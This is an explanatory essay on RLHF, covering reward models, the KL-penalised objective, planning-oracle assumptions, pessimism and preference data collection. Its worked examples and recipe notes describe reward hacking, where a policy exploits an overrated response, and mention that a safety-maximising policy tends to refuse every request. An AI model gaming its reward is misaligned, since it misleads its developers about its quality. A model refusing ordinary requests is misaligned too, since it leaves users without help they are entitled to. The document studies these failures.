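# Reward-model training and policy optimisation in RLHF: how they are done and what theory assumes

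## The two stages and how theory idealises them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. People read two or more responses to the same request and pick the better one. Their choices are used to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will like. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is appealing partly because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

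RLHF first fits a reward model and then optimises the language model against it. Theorists usually treat the fitting as a standard estimation problem on a fixed dataset and assume that the optimisation succeeds perfectly. Real training runs satisfy neither condition, and problems in either stage can make the final model disappointing.

### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text that a user supplies is the prompt, x. The text that comes back is the response, y, a string of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₖ. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole response is the product:

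π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model is a policy whose actions are responses, and π denotes it.

A pretrained model continues text like the web pages it trained on, which often does not help someone asking a question. Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step in fixing this. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training increases the average log π(y | x) over these demonstrations so that the model imitates them. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, π0, from which later optimisation starts.

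A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r̂(x, y). Developers typically build it from a language model by removing the layer that predicts the next token and putting in its place one that outputs a score:

r̂(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the network's internal representation of the text, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. η contains one weight for each number. Training normally adjusts both η and the network that computes φ.

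To get from comparisons to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a true reward r*(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y to y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Liu and colleagues give an example of the data in which a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Fitting a reward model means finding scores that make many such recorded choices probable.

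Only differences in reward affect the formula, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change its result. The data also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer, so they look the same whether everyone slightly prefers one answer or everyone finds the other appalling.

The last piece is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy:

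KL(π ‖ π0) = the average, over responses y sampled from π, of log [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)]

If π0 spreads its probability evenly over four responses and π always gives the same one of them, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. If π and π0 are identical, it is zero. RLHF subtracts this quantity, weighted by a coefficient β, from the average score, and trains the policy to maximise what is left:

J(π) = average of r̂(x, y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

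Without the penalty, the policy can start producing kinds of text that nobody compared, where a high score may reflect a flaw in the reward model rather than the quality of the text.

### From video clips to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which looked better. They then fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, which they compare to the Elo ratings of chess players. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The policy, the labelling and the reward model all ran at once rather than in separate stages, with each feeding the next. The team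 found that fresh feedback kept the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and a KL penalty borrowed from earlier work on dialogue. Training the model to continue a story in a given style took only 5,000 comparisons, after which labellers preferred it to the original 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They blamed part of the problem on collecting labels during training, which made bad labelling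 hard to catch in time. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, freezing it, optimising the policy, and then perhaps repeating the process.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected human comparisons in batches for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the original posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Length explains a little of this, since controlling for it lowered the trained models' scores by about five percentage points. The two-stage procedure that theorists study therefore began largely as a way to make labellers easier to supervise and software easier to debug.

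### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what is now the standard reference recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Earlier work had trained models on one narrow task at a time, whereas InstructGPT was trained on prompts that customers had submitted through OpenAI's API and prompts that labellers wrote. About 40 contractors supplied the human input.

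| Step | Training prompts | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | Written demonstrations | Starting policy |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses per prompt | One reward model, 6 billion parameters |
| Policy optimisation | about 31,000 | Nothing | Policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters |

In each episode of the last step, the policy received a prompt, wrote a response and got a score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each run lasted 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, or about 500 batches, and used each prompt about eight times. The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored policies of every size, including one nearly thirty times larger.

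The KL coefficient β was 0.02, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was small. If training makes a response 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the penalty on that response is about 0.2, because the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10. A reward lead of 0.2 could offset that penalty, and under the Bradley–Terry model such a lead corresponds to winning only 55% of comparisons.

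Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT was also trained on demonstrations and GPT-3 was not. InstructGPT beat OpenAI's own supervised model 73% of the time, which is a fairer measure of what the reward model and the optimiser added. That is still a large gain, and it held up with labellers who had produced none of the training data. Training the largest policy took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

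The optimised models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline by mixing pretraining updates into the final step, and the models they call InstructGPT were trained this way.

They also note that one can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and training a new reward model. In their own project, most comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies already trained with PPO. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on text from the supervised models but used to score text from the policy during PPO.

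### A whole response or one token at a time

Ouyang and colleagues describe their training set-up as a "bandit environment". The name comes from slot machines, where a round ends after the player pulls one lever and collects the payout. In a contextual bandit, the player sees some information before choosing. In their set-up, the prompt is that information, the whole response is a single action, and the reward model's score is the payout. The next prompt does not depend on the last response.

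One can also treat each token as a separate action. *From r to Q* (2024) sets out this token-level decision process in full. The state is all the text so far, the available actions are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the next state is the old text with the chosen token added to the end. Adding a token always has the same, known effect, so only the reward is unknown. In robotics, by contrast, the learner also has to discover how the world will respond to a movement.

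For the objective J, the two views agree exactly. The reward model scores only the finished response, and nearly all implementations give later rewards full weight (a discount factor of 1, in the jargon), so the total reward over all the tokens is just r̂(x, y). The penalty splits up neatly as well, since the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)] = the sum, over tokens t, of log [π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π0(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

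People choose between the two views for convenience. Theorists tend to prefer the bandit view because it lets them avoid reasoning about sequences of decisions. Programmers often need the token-level view because a network produces its output one token at a time, and an algorithm such as PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to a score that arrives only at the end. Ouyang and colleagues used both, with a bandit environment and a KL penalty on each token.

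The equivalence depends on the model writing everything after the prompt. If a user replies or a search returns a web page, the next state includes new text that the model did not choose, so the single-action description no longer fits.

### What theorists assume

In the two-stage abstraction, an analyst is given a set of comparisons, estimates a reward function from it once, and then derives a policy from that fixed estimate. The estimate is usually the maximum-likelihood one, which is the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), early studies typically took the comparisons as given and did not address where they should come from.

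For the second stage, which produces the policy, theorists often assume a planning oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary procedure that solves some problem on request and whose inner workings are left unspecified. "Planning" means working out the best behaviour when the rewards and the workings of the environment are already known. A planning oracle for RLHF therefore takes any reward function and returns the policy with the highest possible J. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) assumes one "to simplify the analysis". It adds that practitioners can approximate the oracle efficiently, for instance by sampling many responses from the reference policy and rejecting most of them.

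The best policy has a simple formula, but computing actual probabilities from it requires adding up a term for every possible response. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the story continuations in the 2019 experiments were 24 tokens long, which allows for more than 10^112 responses to a single prompt. Instead of computing this sum, practitioners train a neural network in small steps and hope it ends up close to the best policy.

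Theorists assume an oracle anyway because it separates two questions that are hard to study together, namely how many comparisons it takes to learn what people want and how to compute a good policy once that is known. The assumption is common across reinforcement learning theory. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) sorts the field by how it treats computation: some researchers ignore it, some count only the calls to an oracle, and some require an algorithm that is efficient from end to end. The last requirement usually can't be met for neural networks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, observes that the "oracle" is then gradient descent on a loss with no worst-case guarantee, and recommends reading bounds on the amount of data as "information-theoretic targets".

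That attitude seems right, but its consequences depend on the theorem. A lower bound on the number of comparisons that any method needs to learn a good policy applies in full to a real optimiser. Other theorems guarantee a good policy from a certain number of comparisons, given an oracle. If the real optimiser stops well short of the best policy, that guarantee no longer applies, and more comparisons will not necessarily restore it.

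The two stages are also not completely separate. As the policy changes, it produces different responses, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls this reward shift and argues that theory should account for it. The quality of the reward model therefore depends on how policy optimisation goes. An error in the reward model may do no harm at first, because the policy never produces the kind of response that triggers it, but matter a great deal once optimisation has found such responses.

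### The two stages in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (distinct from the statisticians' survey of the same title) traces this change through published recipes. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, so no reward model is needed. DeepSeek R1 made this the main part of its training, with a long run on reasoning problems, and used preference reward models only in a final mixed round. Several of the 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and merge them into one. Kimi K3 uses nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 uses more than ten.

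In mathematics and code, where correctness is easy to check, checking answers has replaced much of the use of learned reward models. Developers still need some model of what people prefer for tone, helpfulness and the many requests without a correct answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the production pipeline as "rarely a single pass", with developers repeatedly updating preference data and reward models.

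*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe published in September, puts RLHF last, after several other rounds of reinforcement learning. The team's stated reason is that a learned reward is especially easy to game, so the policy should train against it as briefly as possible. The team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but ignored its human preference labels. All the scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model. The team also left out prompts with complicated instructions, because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response had followed them. Different organisations carried out the two stages, and the one optimising the policy collected no comparisons. This follows the two-stage abstraction almost literally, and it means the reward model never learns from the responses of the policy it is judging.

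It is hard to tell whether the largest laboratories do anything similar. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that the developers of the most complex models have not released the full details. Detailed evidence on how reward models and optimisers behave therefore comes mostly from open reports and academic experiments, often on much smaller models.

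## What the theory proves when optimisation is assumed perfect

### The policy an oracle returns

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the planning oracle under the name "policy improvement oracle". The analysis evaluates the same policy under more than one reward, so J(π; r) denotes the KL-penalised objective J computed with reward r. Training tries to maximise J(π; r̂), where r̂ is the learned reward, but developers want a high J(π; r*), where r* is the true reward.

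The oracle's output has an exact formula:

G(y | x) = π0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This is the Gibbs policy, whose name and form come from statistical physics. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as its standard starting point.

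A short calculation shows why no policy does better. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [G(y | x) / π0(y | x)] + β log Z(x). If we substitute this into the objective for a single prompt, π0 cancels and leaves

J(π; r) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ G)

The policy affects only the KL divergence, which is zero when π equals G and positive otherwise. So G is the unique best policy, and its value is β log Z(x). Any other policy π falls short of that value by exactly β × KL(π ‖ G). This shortfall is the planning error, which is zero by definition for the oracle.

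Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from π0 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.25 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 2.98 | 4.51 | 1.85 |

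At β = 1, the formula multiplies C's probability by e³, or about 20, before rescaling. At β = 0.25 the factor is e¹², about 163,000, and a response with a 1% probability under the reference policy becomes nearly certain. The KL divergence is then about 4.5 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. At the β of 0.02 used for InstructGPT, a reward lead of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 5 × 10²¹, so the exactly optimal policy would almost always give one of the top-scoring responses.

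Earlier theory mostly left out the KL penalty, so the best policy was the one that always gives the highest-scoring response. Xiong and colleagues object that this is a poor model of what developers want. A policy that maximises a reward for safety, for example, tends to refuse every request.

### Where a policy's shortfall comes from

The oracle optimises whatever reward it receives, so the next problem is what happens when that reward is wrong. Take a comparison policy π′, such as the best policy under the true reward, and measure how far the trained policy π falls below it on J(·; r*). Adding and subtracting both policies' values under the learned reward gives

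J(π′; r*) − J(π; r*) = [J(π′; r*) − J(π′; r̂)] + [J(π′; r̂) − J(π; r̂)] + [J(π; r̂) − J(π; r*)]

In each outer bracket the policy stays the same and only the reward changes, so the KL penalties cancel and a difference in average reward remains. In the middle bracket the reward stays the same, so the identity for J(π; r) applies to both policies and β log Z(x) cancels. The result is

shortfall = underrating + overrating + β × KL(π ‖ G) − β × KL(π′ ‖ G)

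Underrating is the average of r* − r̂ over the comparison policy's responses. Overrating is the average of r̂ − r* over the trained policy's own responses. The third term is the planning error, where G now denotes the Gibbs policy of the learned reward. The last term can only reduce the shortfall, and many proofs drop it. Xiong and colleagues prove the version in which the oracle removes the planning error.

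These quantities can behave very differently, as the example with three responses shows. Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 3 when its true reward is 0. With β = 0.25, the best policy under the true reward gives B 96% of the time and has a true value of 0.70. The table compares it with two trained policies, the oracle's output and one from a hypothetical optimiser that has moved most of the probability from A to B but hasn't found C's high score.

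| | Oracle's policy | Half-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.04%, 1%, 99% | 10%, 89%, 1% |
| Underrating | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Overrating | 2.970 | 0.030 |
| Planning error | 0 | 1.132 |
| Deduction, β × KL(π′ ‖ G) | −1.148 | −1.148 |
| Shortfall | 1.820 | 0.012 |

The oracle's policy has a true value of −1.12, well below the 0.29 of the reference policy it started from. The half-trained policy has a large planning error but is almost as good as the best policy. Perfect optimisation is therefore desirable only to the extent that the reward is accurate. A developer who tested this reward model on the reference policy's responses would see little wrong, since its scores for them are only 0.03 too high on average.

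Overrating is much harder to control than underrating because the optimiser chose the policy using the same scores that contain the errors. An analyst can fix the comparison policy before seeing any data, and errors on its responses then behave like errors in an ordinary survey. The trained policy, however, favours responses that the reward model happened to score too highly. If 1,000 responses are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the errors average out to about zero, but the top-scoring response will typically be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations. Xiong and colleagues note that the reward error and the policy both depend on the same dataset, so standard results about averages of independent errors do not apply.

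### How much comparisons reveal about rewards

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) worked out what guarantees are possible with a fixed set of comparisons. They assume the true reward is linear, r*(x, y) = η* · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known list of d features and the weights η* are unknown. They also assume people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and they estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which gives η̂. The analysis has no KL penalty, so the policy gives the response with the highest estimated reward.

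Their result about the estimate is reassuring. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small correction term,

‖η̂ − η*‖ ≤ (C / γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a fixed constant. The bars denote the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true reward gaps over all the pairs of responses that people compared, so this measure of error depends on the data. The error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and halving it takes four times as many.

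γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap that the analysis allows. When two responses are equally good, the slope is 1/4. When the gap is 10, one response wins 99.995% of the time and the slope is about 1/22,000. Nearly everyone then gives the same answer, so each comparison provides very little information about the size of the gap. The error bound divides by γ, so the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows as 1/γ². That number is about 30 million times larger when the largest gap is 10 than when all gaps are close to zero.

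Even in favourable cases the bound is loose. With 4,096 features and the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released, √(d/n) is about 0.25. Dividing by γ, which is at most 1/4, raises this to at least 1, before including the constant C. The bound is more useful for showing how error changes with more data than for predicting the error of a particular reward model.

The guarantee also covers InstructGPT's rankings, which OpenAI split into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate fitted to these pairs converges at the same rate in n, although fitting whole rankings directly uses a large dataset more efficiently.

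### A case where more comparisons do not help

A reward model can predict reward gaps well on the pairs that people compared and still lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with one prompt and four responses, each described by three features. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). People compare responses 1 and 2 n − 1 times, and responses 2 and 3 once.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after an unlucky comparison |
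|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Response 4 is the best, though no comparison includes it. Its reward can still be inferred because it has only the second feature, which is the only difference between responses 1 and 2. The many comparisons between those two therefore give an accurate estimate of that feature's effect on reward.

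The problem comes from the first feature, because only one answer in the data bears on it. Response 3 is better than response 2, but under the Bradley–Terry model people will prefer response 2 about 27% of the time. If that happens, maximum likelihood makes the weight on the first feature as large as the analysis permits, since no other answer contradicts it. When n is large, this produces the estimated rewards in the table. The policy then picks response 1, which is one point worse than response 4.

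The proof bounds the average loss by multiplying three numbers. The unlucky answer has a probability of at least 0.26, the other comparisons give a sensible estimate of the second weight at least half the time, and the loss when both happen is at least 1. The average loss is therefore at least 0.13, which is rounded down to 0.1 in the theorem. This bound holds for every n above 1, so collecting more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 does not lower it.

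This is consistent with the reassuring result about estimation. With 10,000 comparisons, the weight on the first feature can be wrong by about 2.4. Only one pair in 10,000 depends on that weight, so the error contributes 0.024 to the data-dependent measure. An average over the compared pairs can be small even when the error in a rarely tested direction is large, and the policy may depend on that direction.

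The example is artificial, with one comparison deliberately isolated from the rest. It proves that maximum likelihood can fail, but doesn't show how often it does on real preference data. Still, it is easy to imagine the same failure in a language model. If only a few comparisons involve some unusual feature of text, a couple of odd judgements could decide whether the policy adopts it.

### Pessimism

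Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to judge each policy by the worst reward that the data leave plausible. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the weights η̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect all the weights close enough to η̂, by the data-dependent measure, that the true weights are almost certainly among them.
3. For each policy, find its lowest average reward under any of those weights, then choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

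In the four-response example, the plausible weights almost certainly include the true ones. If they do, response 1's lowest value can't be above its true reward of −0.9, however well it scored in step 1. Response 3 has no features, so its value is 0 whatever the weights are. Response 4's lowest value is slightly below 0.1 when n is large, because the data estimate the second feature's weight well. With fewer comparisons, the method may choose response 3 instead of response 4, which gives only 0.1 less reward. The method avoids response 1 because it treats a high score based on one comparison as uncertain.

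The general guarantee is that the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

(1 / γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × coverage factor

The coverage factor is large when the best policy's responses differ from a chosen baseline in features that rarely differed between the compared responses, and it shrinks as the comparisons test those features more often. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When the dataset is large enough, for any method there is a problem on which it loses at least a constant times the coverage limit times √(d/n). Pessimism is therefore close to the best possible use of a fixed dataset in terms of d, n and coverage.

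The baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Even when the difference between two responses is well measured, the plausible reward of a single response may have no lower limit. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed feature vector from every response's features, and suggest using the vector that is most common in the data. The monograph by Chen and colleagues instead subtracts the average reward of a "calibration" policy.

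Pessimism works by removing the overrating from the shortfall formula. Xiong and colleagues show this with the KL penalty included, by subtracting from each response's estimated reward an uncertainty margin wide enough that the result almost certainly lies below the true reward. Overrating then cannot be positive. Underrating increases, but by at most two margins per response, and it is averaged over the comparison policy's responses. The data therefore need to cover only the responses of one good policy, and the optimiser can search all other responses without finding one that the lowered reward overrates.

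Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version that applies the margin to a policy's average features instead of to individual responses. If the baseline is the reference policy's average features, the reference policy has no uncertainty. The resulting policy is then almost certainly at least as good as the reference policy, however poor the data are. But the planning oracle can't compute this policy because the oracle accepts only rewards for individual responses, so Xiong and colleagues favour response-by-response margins for use with real optimisers.

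Computing an exact uncertainty margin for a neural network is generally impractical, so developers use several approximations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary KL penalty is one of them, because it keeps the policy near text that the data cover. This is only partly convincing, because the penalty treats all responses that are equally rare under the reference policy the same way, whether or not people have compared similar responses. In the three-response example, the policy still gave the overrated response 99% of the time with a penalty of β = 0.25.

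### When actions change what happens next

Robots and models that converse with users act in environments they cannot fully predict. Theorists treat these problems as general decision processes, in which the learner has to discover both what people want and how the environment behaves. Much of this work tries to separate the two tasks, because trial runs are often easier to collect than human judgements.

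*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) completely separates exploring the environment from collecting human feedback. Its algorithm first learns a model of the environment without human feedback, using a "reward-free" oracle that guarantees the model will predict the next state accurately, on average, whichever policy is acting. The algorithm then looks for pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in ways that earlier pairs have not tested, and runs them to produce trajectories, or records of states and actions. People compare the trajectories only after this collection is finished. The algorithm then estimates the reward by maximum likelihood and selects the policy with the highest predicted reward.

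With this design, the number of human comparisons needed depends on the complexity of the reward and not on that of the environment. Zhan and colleagues contrast it with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which also needs more feedback as the number of actions and the square of the number of states grow. In an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions, where the reward has 10 features and totals at most 1 per trajectory, the main terms of the two bounds for the same accuracy are about 9,000 for the newer algorithm and 40 million for the older one. These are upper limits that leave out constants and some other factors, so the real difference could be much smaller. The newer algorithm still has to run many trials in the environment, but people don't have to judge those trials.

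Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, convert preferences into rewards while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm runs. Their interface keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the comparisons collected so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, the interface checks whether all of these functions give roughly the same difference in reward between that trajectory and a fixed one. If they do, it returns a reward without any new human comparisons. Otherwise, people compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface estimates the difference in reward from the share of votes. It then discards the reward functions that fit the results poorly.

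Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more trials in the environment than it would with ordinary rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how hard the reward is to learn and how much error the algorithm can tolerate. They assume an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy even when every reward is slightly wrong, rather than a perfect planner. Many algorithms with proven guarantees have this property, including those for environments small enough to list every state in a table. But it protects only against errors that are small everywhere. In the three-response example, the reward model was right about two responses and wrong by 3 on the other, which is more than any reasonable tolerance.

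This work on general decision processes also gives planning oracles a more detailed definition than RLHF theory does. *FLAMBE*, by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), shows how to learn a model of the environment once and then plan for any reward without collecting more data. It assumes oracles for fitting the model and for drawing samples from it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, distinguish three kinds of oracle:

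| Oracle | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | An environment model, a reward and a policy | How good each action is if that policy then takes over |
| Policy planning | An environment model and a reward | How good each action is if the best policy then takes over |
| Constrained planning | A reward and a set of plausible environment models | The highest value of each action across those models |

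Each of these oracles may be wrong by a stated amount, averaged over some set of situations, whereas the oracle of Xiong and colleagues returns the Gibbs policy exactly. Huang and colleagues also find that, with the best known methods, both forms of planning take far more computation than evaluation.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The main results differ in what they take for granted:

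| Work | True reward | Comparisons | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear in fixed features | Fixed dataset that covers the best policy | Exact, without a KL penalty |
| Xiong and colleagues, fixed dataset | Linear in fixed features | Fixed dataset that covers the comparison policy | Exact, with a KL penalty |
| Zhan and colleagues | Linear in fixed features | Chosen by the algorithm | Exact choice from a set of policies |
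| Wang and colleagues | Belongs to a known class of functions | Chosen by the algorithm | Nearly optimal despite small reward errors |

All four assume that a true reward exists. This implies that preferences are transitive, meaning that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they should usually prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues point out that psychologists have been finding exceptions since the 1960s, and no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They therefore also study a goal that needs no reward, the von Neumann winner, which is a policy whose output people prefer at least half the time against that of any other policy. In a symmetrical cycle like rock, paper, scissors, this policy gives each response a third of the time. Finding it means solving a game between two policies, so the shortfall formula no longer applies.

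The theorists also assume that they know how reward gaps translate into votes. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify without this knowledge, even with only two candidate rules for turning gaps into votes. The same is true if people always choose the better option, because their choices then reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Those distances matter whenever a policy must choose between a safe, middling outcome and a gamble. They also matter for language models, because the Gibbs policy depends on the size of each reward relative to β.

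Theorists also assume realisability, which means that the reward model's class contains the true reward. If it doesn't, even unlimited data will produce only the best approximation in the class, and the remaining errors may fall on exactly the responses that optimisation makes more likely.

Zhu and colleagues also depart from practice by assuming fixed features, for simplicity. When they let the reward depend nonlinearly on its parameters, their error bound gained a term that does not shrink as people make more comparisons. They left removing this term as an open problem. With infinite data, the true parameters still minimise the training loss, but this is a weaker result because other parameters may also minimise it and training may not find any minimiser.

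In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) set out to remove the assumption of exact planning. They criticise earlier analyses for plugging an estimated reward into the Gibbs formula and treating the result as the trained policy. They instead analyse gradient ascent, which improves the policy in small steps, on a limited set of n prompts. Their bound on the shortfall after T steps has one term that shrinks like 1/√n and another that shrinks like T^(−1/4). When each step uses only a random sample of the data, as in practice, the second term shrinks like T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

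For this result, Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available, which removes the problem of learning from comparisons. They also keep the features fixed and consider only policies with the Gibbs form. Under these conditions, every point to which gradient ascent could converge is equally good, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. They study an imperfect optimiser with a perfect reward, whereas Zhu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues assume perfect optimisation of an imperfect reward. A real training run has errors in both, and reducing one error can increase the other, as happened with the half-trained policy.

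## Collecting comparisons, once or in rounds

The offline theorems start from a fixed set of comparisons and require only that it cover the responses of a good policy. In practice, that coverage depends mostly on decisions developers make before they train any reward model. Lambert calls collecting the comparisons one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data together with its collection methods.

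### Prompts, responses and labellers

Some developers have labellers write the prompts. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of chat models, each labeller wrote a prompt and chose between two responses to it. Other developers sample prompts from logs of real conversations with chatbots. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends prompts that the supervised model struggles with. This makes sense because two good answers to an easy question are hard for a labeller to rank.

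With a fixed budget, a developer can collect comparisons for more prompts or compare more responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's labellers saw at once, yields 36 pairs, but all 36 concern the same prompt. Meta showed labellers only two responses per prompt so that it could collect more varied prompts. It made the two responses more different by sampling them from different variants of its model and varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

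Lambert reports that practitioners want comparisons to be on-policy, though they use the term loosely to mean responses from the same family of models as the one being trained. Each model has its own typical phrasing and mistakes, and a reward model needs training on the ones it will have to score. He adds that this need is not well documented.

Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. Such a contract might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early data. Many new teams therefore use labels from an AI model or take someone else's reward model. GPT-4 labelled two public datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of such data and that GPT-4 favours its own responses. It scored 86% on RewardBench,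 a test of preference judgements. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the limit is presumably higher now, but a newer labeller could still favour text that resembles its own.

Developers also decide how finely to grade each preference. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers marked the strength of each preference on a scale with no midpoint. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Meta's labellers chose from four grades, the lowest being "negligibly better/ unsure", and Meta used these grades to push the scores of clearly different responses further apart.

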